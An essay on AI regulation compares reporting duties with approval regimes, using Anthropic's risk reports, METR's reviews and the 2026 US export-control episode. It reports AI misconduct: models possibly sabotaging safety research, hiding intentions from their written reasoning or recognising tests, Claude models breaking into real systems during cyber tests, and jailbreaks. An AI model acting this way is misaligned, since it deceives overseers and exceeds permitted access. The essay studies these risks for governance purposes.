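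Occasionally the effect is larger. James Watkins, the US energy secretary, told Congress in 1992 that officials had been under pressure to pick a design for a new reactor to make material for nuclear weapons. "Thank God for NEPA," he said, referring to the National Environmental Policy Act, because they might have picked the wrong design if the law had not made them do a study first.

The cost of an investigation can also change conduct, whatever the investigation would have found. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen pointed out in 2002 that agencies often alter a project until its effects are small enough to avoid a full environmental impact statement. An AI law that required a deeper investigation above some level of ability might similarly encourage developers to add safeguards. It might also encourage them to choose tests on which their models score below that level.

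There is better evidence about reporting in general. From the late 1990s, a US law required water suppliers to report contaminants and violations to their customers every year, but only larger suppliers had to mail the reports directly. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003, and estimated that the duty to mail reports cut violations among the larger ones by 30 to 44 per cent. This strongly supports reporting, but the law already set a limit for each contaminant, so customers could see at once whether their supplier had exceeded one.

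An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when investigators have a reason to be honest. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories reduced their pollution. The worst polluters, who faced the heaviest penalties, reduced it most. Honest reports therefore changed conduct where a regulator could close a factory, but the experiment does not show whether they would have done so without that power.

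### What Anthropic reported and what METR disputed

Frontier AI developers have tried this approach for a much shorter time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or tampering with the training of their successors. Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026 because it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research. It began issuing regular Risk Reports the same month. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed all of these reports at least in part.

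| Anthropic's report | Its conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Risk very low but not fully negligible | Agreed, but thought the models could have bad motives without writing them down |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed, but thought the model might recognise tests |
| Automated research, in the February 2026 Risk Report | Risk very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
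| Automated research, in the August 2026 Risk Report | Risk low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The most revealing dispute was over a staff survey in which, Anthropic reported, none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that three of them had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and the reviewers worried that the follow-up had pressured them. The survey was also small. By the method used earlier for clean test runs, even 16 sincere noes from a random sample would be consistent with up to about 17 per cent of staff disagreeing.

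Anthropic relied on survey evidence again in its February Risk Report, where it counted a missing answer as a no. METR (2026) wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because, since the release, its own tests had gone well and nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. In its sabotage review, METR had also been reassured by weeks of public use. A regulator deciding before release would not have had this evidence, which existed only because Anthropic had already taken the risk of releasing the model.

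The February report would have failed if Anthropic had needed to show safety to METR's satisfaction, but under a duty to report, METR's judgment had no effect on the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took the planned changes into account and still found the conclusion poorly supported.

The timing also limited what the reviews could change. METR published its verdict on the February report in May, after Anthropic had announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed the models that existed on 15 July. If those models had crossed the early-warning threshold, the public learned of it almost four months later.

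### What the reviews changed

The clearest effect was on the reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR's significant objections fell from 6 to 3 and its minor ones from 17 to 9 over several drafts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor objections, but objections about recognising tests and measuring hidden reasoning remained.

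A question from METR led Anthropic to find a mistake in its report. Anthropic reads the reasoning that its models write out as they work, partly to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out while still having them. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and corrected the report.

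METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind, and Anthropic suggested steps toward doing so. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot", in the words of *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The earlier exchange either had not stopped the practice or had not revealed how common it was. Anthropic admitted in the same report that it had let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. Karnofsky hoped Risk Reports would contain admissions like these.

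Outside readers also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests because a partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had overlooked and found a fourth break-in. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

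The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about the incident when it judged that model's sabotage risk very low the next month. Anthropic attributes the access to a faulty set-up, so knowing about the incident might not have changed the verdict, but a reviewer would have wanted to ask about it.

METR agreed in every published review that the overall risk was low or very low, so nobody has seen whether Anthropic would hold back a model because an outside reviewer of its report judged the risk too high.

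### Standards, incidents and the California law

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy is the best evidence that requiring developers to meet a standard achieves more than requiring them to write a report. He says researchers prioritized the filters against weapons requests largely because the policy required models to resist attempts at misuse.

Karnofsky thinks staff responded mainly because everybody knew that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal, and that the threat of a pause mattered less. He also credits the report that Anthropic wrote to show it had met the standard. Compiling it revealed where the safeguards were weakest, and when colleagues later proposed loosening a filter, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report had influence partly because there was a standard to measure the change against.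 This is one person's account, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that reporting a flaw is often not enough to get it fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed them partly on its models' tendencies to reason their way to a convenient conclusion and to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It changed its practices within about a month of disclosing the incidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of such incidents. The earlier warnings may have helped staff to recognise the problem, but only actual harm led the companies to slow the training.

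There is hardly any public evidence about whether California's SB 53 has changed how carefully developers behave. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with the summaries the law requires, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of the company's own policy. Developers send their assessments of internal use to a state office, so outsiders cannot compare them. From 2027 the office must publish yearly reports on safety incidents, but these will combine the details and omit the companies' names.

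Anthropic's response to SB 53 is an early sign that companies will promise less when a court can hold them to it. Because the law makes developers comply with the framework they publish, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, complains that this framework is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

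### When a finding leads to action

The water companies improved when customers could read the results, but those customers had legal limits to compare the results with. A reader of a Risk Report has only the company's word that a risk is "very low". Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that companies and outside investigators should publish far more of the underlying evidence. Other developers could then copy methods that work. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, could dispute the conclusions and judge whether the investigators had done a good job. Some evidence has to stay secret because it would help rivals or attackers. METR, which saw the full text of the 2025 report, thought Anthropic's deletions were reasonable.

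Uncovering the training pressure and the fourth break-in depended on METR's access to private information, so publication would not have revealed either. Anthropic decides how much access to give. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it did not remove anything. METR has since had much greater access for its work on automated research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR's published criticisms show that it can disagree with Anthropic, though a reviewer that expects to need access again may choose its disputes carefully.

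Someone also has to be able to act on what the readers find. The Forest Service's statement gave state and county officials information they could use under their own powers, and Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory. METR could only publish its opinion that the February report was inadequate. A law could keep the duty to investigate and still give such an opinion some force, for instance by letting a regulator suspend a release until the developer answers it.

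Poor investigations must also carry a penalty, or a developer can satisfy the duty with a superficial one. *Seven County* reduced that penalty for US agencies. Under a voluntary policy, the only penalty may be embarrassment. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* alleges that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside customers well before 7 April 2026 without publishing the discussion of the model's risks that its policy required. The allegation relies on dates inferred from Anthropic's announcements. In May, the company revised its rules on when it updates its assessment of a single model.

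Nobody has measured how much each of these conditions matters for AI. Williams and Freund observed in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, so almost all the evidence comes from one developer that chose to publish and picked its own reviewers. A company that reported only because the law required it might behave differently.

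## How official approval differs from private judgement

METR thought that the risk Anthropic described in February 2026 was very low but that Anthropic's report had failed to show this. A private assessor can hold both opinions. A regulator required to decide on the report alone would have had to reject it, even if every official privately agreed with METR that the risk was very low.

### Believing a claim and accepting it

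The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out the underlying distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In Cohen's terms, people believe a claim if they tend to feel that it is true when they think about it. They can't choose that feeling, which can range from an inkling to certainty. They accept a claim if they decide to use it as a premise when working out what to do. Acceptance has no degrees, since a claim either is a premise or is not.

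A person can accept a claim without believing it, and vice versa. A defence lawyer accepts during a trial that the client is innocent, whatever the lawyer believes. A juror who has heard rumours of a defendant's earlier crimes may feel sure the defendant is guilty, but should vote to acquit if the evidence in court is weak. In Cohen's view, a verdict should declare what the jurors accept.

An approval is also an acceptance, made on behalf of people who mostly haven't seen the evidence. This is why a rule can govern approvals even though it can't make anybody think a risk is low. A legislature can tell officials when to accept that a model is safe enough, when to refuse, and what evidence to consider. An honest official can then refuse approval while privately thinking the model would probably do no harm.

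A private reader can be fairly sure of each of ten claims in a safety case and still doubt that all ten are true. But an official who has accepted all ten as premises must also accept whatever follows from them, including the case's conclusion. If ten teams each sign off one claim, a regulator could approve a model that no single person would have approved after looking at the whole argument. Somebody therefore has to judge the argument as a whole before anyone signs.

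Regulators also face constraints that private analysts don't. An analyst who can't decide may suspend judgement indefinitely, but if a regulator hasn't decided by the launch date, the model either goes on sale or stays off the market, depending on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator also can't change its mind as easily as an analyst can, because withdrawing an approval may shut down services that hospitals and businesses have built on the model. It therefore needs to state its standard in advance, apply it equally to every company, and give reasons that a company or a court can dispute.

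These constraints can make officials slower and less accurate than a well-informed outsider. But they also let people who can't examine the evidence find out what an approval means, and complain if the regulator breaks its own rules.

### The same facts and different answers

In an invented example, releasing a model brings benefits worth 1 unit, and a disaster would cost 50. If p is the probability of a disaster, the release pays on average when:

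1 − 50p > 0, which means p < 2 per cent

Suppose an analyst estimates a model's risk at 1 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 5 per cent, and says the model is "probably fine". If the law requires 95 per cent confidence that the risk is under 2 per cent, a regulator reading the same analysis must refuse approval, because much of the range lies above 2 per cent.

The analyst's confidence depends on how likely each part of the range is. Suppose the true risk has a 95 per cent chance of lying within the range and follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 per cent. The analyst can then be about 80 per cent confident that the risk is under 2 per cent. That is enough for the analyst to say "probably" but not enough for the regulator, even though the two agree on all the facts.

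The refusal gives up a benefit that would, on average, exceed the harm. The average risk across the analyst's range is about 1.4 per cent, because the range extends further above 1 per cent than below it. A release would therefore cause an average loss of 0.7 units and bring a gain of 1. The table shows what would happen with 100 such models.

| Policy | Benefits | Expected disasters | Net gain |
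|---|---|---|---|
| Release all 100 | 100 | 1.4, costing 70 | 30 |
| Refuse all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study them further, then release only the 80 or so with a risk under 2 per cent | 80 | 0.7, costing 36 | 44, minus the cost of the studies |

If the analyst's figures are right and nobody can improve on them, refusing all 100 models loses 30 units, and a legislature should consider requiring less confidence. But the figures may come from developers who want to release their models. If the true risks were 50% higher, releasing all 100 would cause 2.1 disasters and 105 units of harm, which is more than the benefits. A refusal may also be only temporary. Studying the models first is better than releasing them all if the studies and the delay together lose less than 14 units.

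Executives could reach a third answer from the same analysis. Suppose their company would receive the whole benefit of a release but would go bankrupt after paying 10 of the 50 units of damage. The company can then expect to gain from the release as long as the risk is under 10 per cent, and the analyst's entire range is below that. The executives could meet a 95 per cent confidence requirement and approve the release without misreading any evidence.

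A company's own leaders may approve its models, as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do with its Risk Reports. Their signature is an official approval because staff may act on it and the company takes responsibility. But the people who sign also choose the standard, and most of those at risk have no right to see the full reasons or to appeal. A company could reduce the problem by publishing its limit on risk before testing and calculating that limit from the harm to everyone, including harm the company would never have to pay for.

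### What a signature attests

According to guidance from Britain's HSE, its acceptance of an offshore safety case means that the operator's approach should be capable of controlling the risks if the operator follows it. Acceptance does not certify that the platform is safe. Inspectors check later whether the operator is following the approach. The operator keeps the legal duty to protect its workers, and it must follow the accepted case and review it thoroughly at least every five years. If the HSE rejects a case, the operator can appeal.

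If acceptance moved responsibility to the regulator, an operator might keep quiet about a known hazard and later argue that the HSE had approved the platform. The disadvantage of leaving responsibility with the operator is that the public may take "accepted" to mean "safe". An AI regulator could avoid this by stating in each approval which claims it had checked itself, which it had taken from the developer, and which uses the approval covers.

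In financial auditing, by contrast, a company's directors prepare its accounts, and the auditor must investigate them and report an opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor has reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter. If the auditor finds serious errors throughout, the opinion is adverse. If the auditor can't get enough evidence and the gaps could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, stating that they give no opinion.

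Auditors therefore have to investigate and report their findings, but they don't have to approve the accounts. Others decide what follows from the report. The US securities regulator generally won't accept accounts with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer as meeting its filing requirements, so a listed company needs a better result. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, kept spending even though its auditors issued a disclaimer every year from its first full audit in 2018 to 2025. For AI, a legislature could likewise let outside assessors report that they can't tell whether a model is safe, and have a separate rule forbidding the release of any model that receives such a report.

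A clean audit opinion doesn't guarantee that a company will survive. KPMG gave one to the British construction company Carillion in March 2017, and Carillion collapsed the following January. In 2023 the UK's accounting regulator fined KPMG £21 million for poor audit work, including failing to gather enough evidence. An auditor who had investigated carefully would have had a defence even though the company failed. But auditors are paid by the companies they examine, so they may not give an adverse opinion even when they are free to.

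The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the maker does much of the checking behind an official approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after Boeing employees had made many of the technical findings on the agency's behalf under a long-standing system of delegation. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without pilot input when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change.

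Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents in that role reported feeling undue pressure.

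Airlines and foreign regulators relied on the FAA's certificate, which didn't show how much of the work Boeing had done. It is hard for a regulator to avoid delegating work when the company has most of the expertise, and delegation is likely to be common in AI for the same reason. But someone at the regulator has to understand the whole system well enough to notice when a change in one part invalidates an earlier finding.

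The FAA also had difficulty acting on its own doubts. After the Lion Air crash, its staff estimated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA would have been very unlikely to approve the aircraft if it had had such an estimate before the first flight, but once the aircraft was in service, somebody had to decide to withdraw permission. A regulator can prepare for this by stating in each approval what new evidence would lead it to suspend that approval.

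### The US government's interventions in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

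Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Three days after that, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that requiring them to would halt new releases across the industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official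 in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5,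 Fable 5 export restrictions*.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It released the model widely on 9 July, after what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called a "green light". A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light.

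Adam Conner, of the think tank the Center for American Progress, thinks the government now has a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System", a phrase from the full title of his October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the full argument that no single step created a licence, but once the government had forced one company's models off the market, the next company could hardly treat a request as optional. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

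The White House is right that the order itself creates no licence. Before the controls on Anthropic, a lawyer could reasonably have expected that to settle the matter. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without support from a statute. But the Commerce Department used export-control powers it already claimed to have, and Anthropic complied without a court testing them. Conner's description fits the companies' experience better than the official one. Anthropic and OpenAI each waited for the officials' decision before offering their models widely, and both reported it when it came.

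### Approval without published criteria

It is harder to tell what those decisions attested to, because the government finished its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework didn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and that various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in each review. The framework was still secret when Conner wrote in October.

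A customer who hears that the government cleared GPT-5.6 can't tell which dangers officials considered. The executive order's tests concern cyber abilities, so a favourable result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone checked whether the model could help make a biological weapon. Outsiders also can't tell why Fable 5 became acceptable after 18 days. The new filter may have fixed a real danger, officials may have decided that the danger had been minor from the start, or Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation may have persuaded them. The next developer would draw a different lesson from each explanation about how to get a model approved.

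Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress worries that an administration could use the same powers to punish critics or help favoured companies. The public evidence doesn't show that this happened in June. Published criteria would at least let outsiders compare how officials treated similar models. Without them, neither companies nor officials can prove whether a decision was fair.

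The government has some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a jailbreak might help attackers use it, and a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. Officials facing an imminent cyberattack may also have to act before they can write a full explanation. But they can keep a test secret and still publish the standard it measures, just as examiners publish a syllabus without the questions. They can also explain an urgent decision afterwards, as aviation regulators do when they ground aircraft at short notice and then explain what the operator must do before flying again.

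In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration asking for much of what an ordinary approval process would have. They asked what its standards were, which officials made the decisions, and whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a danger that justified withdrawing a model. They warned that customers may choose a Chinese model if they can't predict whether an American one will stay available. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

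Anthropic has proposed one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Even a flawed public scale would let Anthropic and the Commerce Department identify what they disagreed about, though a regulator might not want to adopt one written by the companies it would apply to.

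Publishing test results would help in the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Readers have only Anthropic's account of that agreement. In June, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

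### What dissent to record

Some of the people who know most about frontier models disagree with decisions their employers have made or may soon make. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. They said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

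OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That last point matters because some employees want to reserve future models for internal use. The government's voluntary framework gives officials access before a company releases a model to trusted partners, so they might never get access to a model that stays inside the company.

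The employees' doubts are private and anonymous. A reader can't tell how many colleagues disagree, or whether 20 people who share a view reached it separately or all heard about the same alarming test. An employee who says a model is unsafe to release might think the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when the company's estimate is 1 per cent. Another might accept the 1 per cent and consider it far too high. A third might trust the estimate but not the executives who will act on it. Answering the first objection requires better evidence, the second an argument about how much risk is acceptable, and the third a different person to make the decision.

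An institution that wants to use dissent should record more than a vote. In a hypothetical case, an engineer objects to a claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The engineer puts the yearly chance of a serious failure at 5 per cent, against an official estimate of 1 per cent, because the model hid its reasoning in 2 of 40 tests. The record would include both figures, the tests, and what would change the engineer's mind, such as another team repeating the tests without finding concealment. Whoever approves the model would add a written reply before signing.

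The record has to reach the person making the decision. The night before Challenger's last launch, Allan McDonald, Morton Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch, so a manager in Utah signed it. The presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. A rule requiring every unresolved objection to accompany the recommendation would have given them both facts.

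Some regulators already have procedures for employees who disagree with an official decision. Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" about a safety decision. A panel examines it, a senior manager answers in writing, and the employee can appeal and ask the commission to publish the documents.

The US Food and Drug Administration published its staff's disagreements when it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021. Its outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence of benefit to patients inadequate, and its own statisticians had objected. The agency approved the drug because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients. The published reviews showed that the approval rested on this inference, so doctors and insurers knew what was in dispute when they made their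 own decisions. Medicare, the government health insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. The manufacturer discontinued Aduhelm in 2024.

Companies have reasons to avoid recording employees' warnings, since a lawyer could use them against the company after an accident. If every objection stopped a release, managers might also discourage objections, and a single mistaken employee could block a useful model. It seems better to require an answer to each objection than to give every dissenter a veto. If a company must show that its model is safe, an objection that nobody can answer would still count against the release, because it is a defeater that the safety case hasn't dealt with.

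If employees are afraid to speak, a lack of recorded dissent is weak evidence that they agree. A company could ask staff for their estimates anonymously before managers announce a view, and publish the spread of answers. If anyone later changes an answer, as five employees did in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, the company should publish both answers and the reason for the change, so that readers can judge whether the person corrected a misunderstanding or gave in to pressure.
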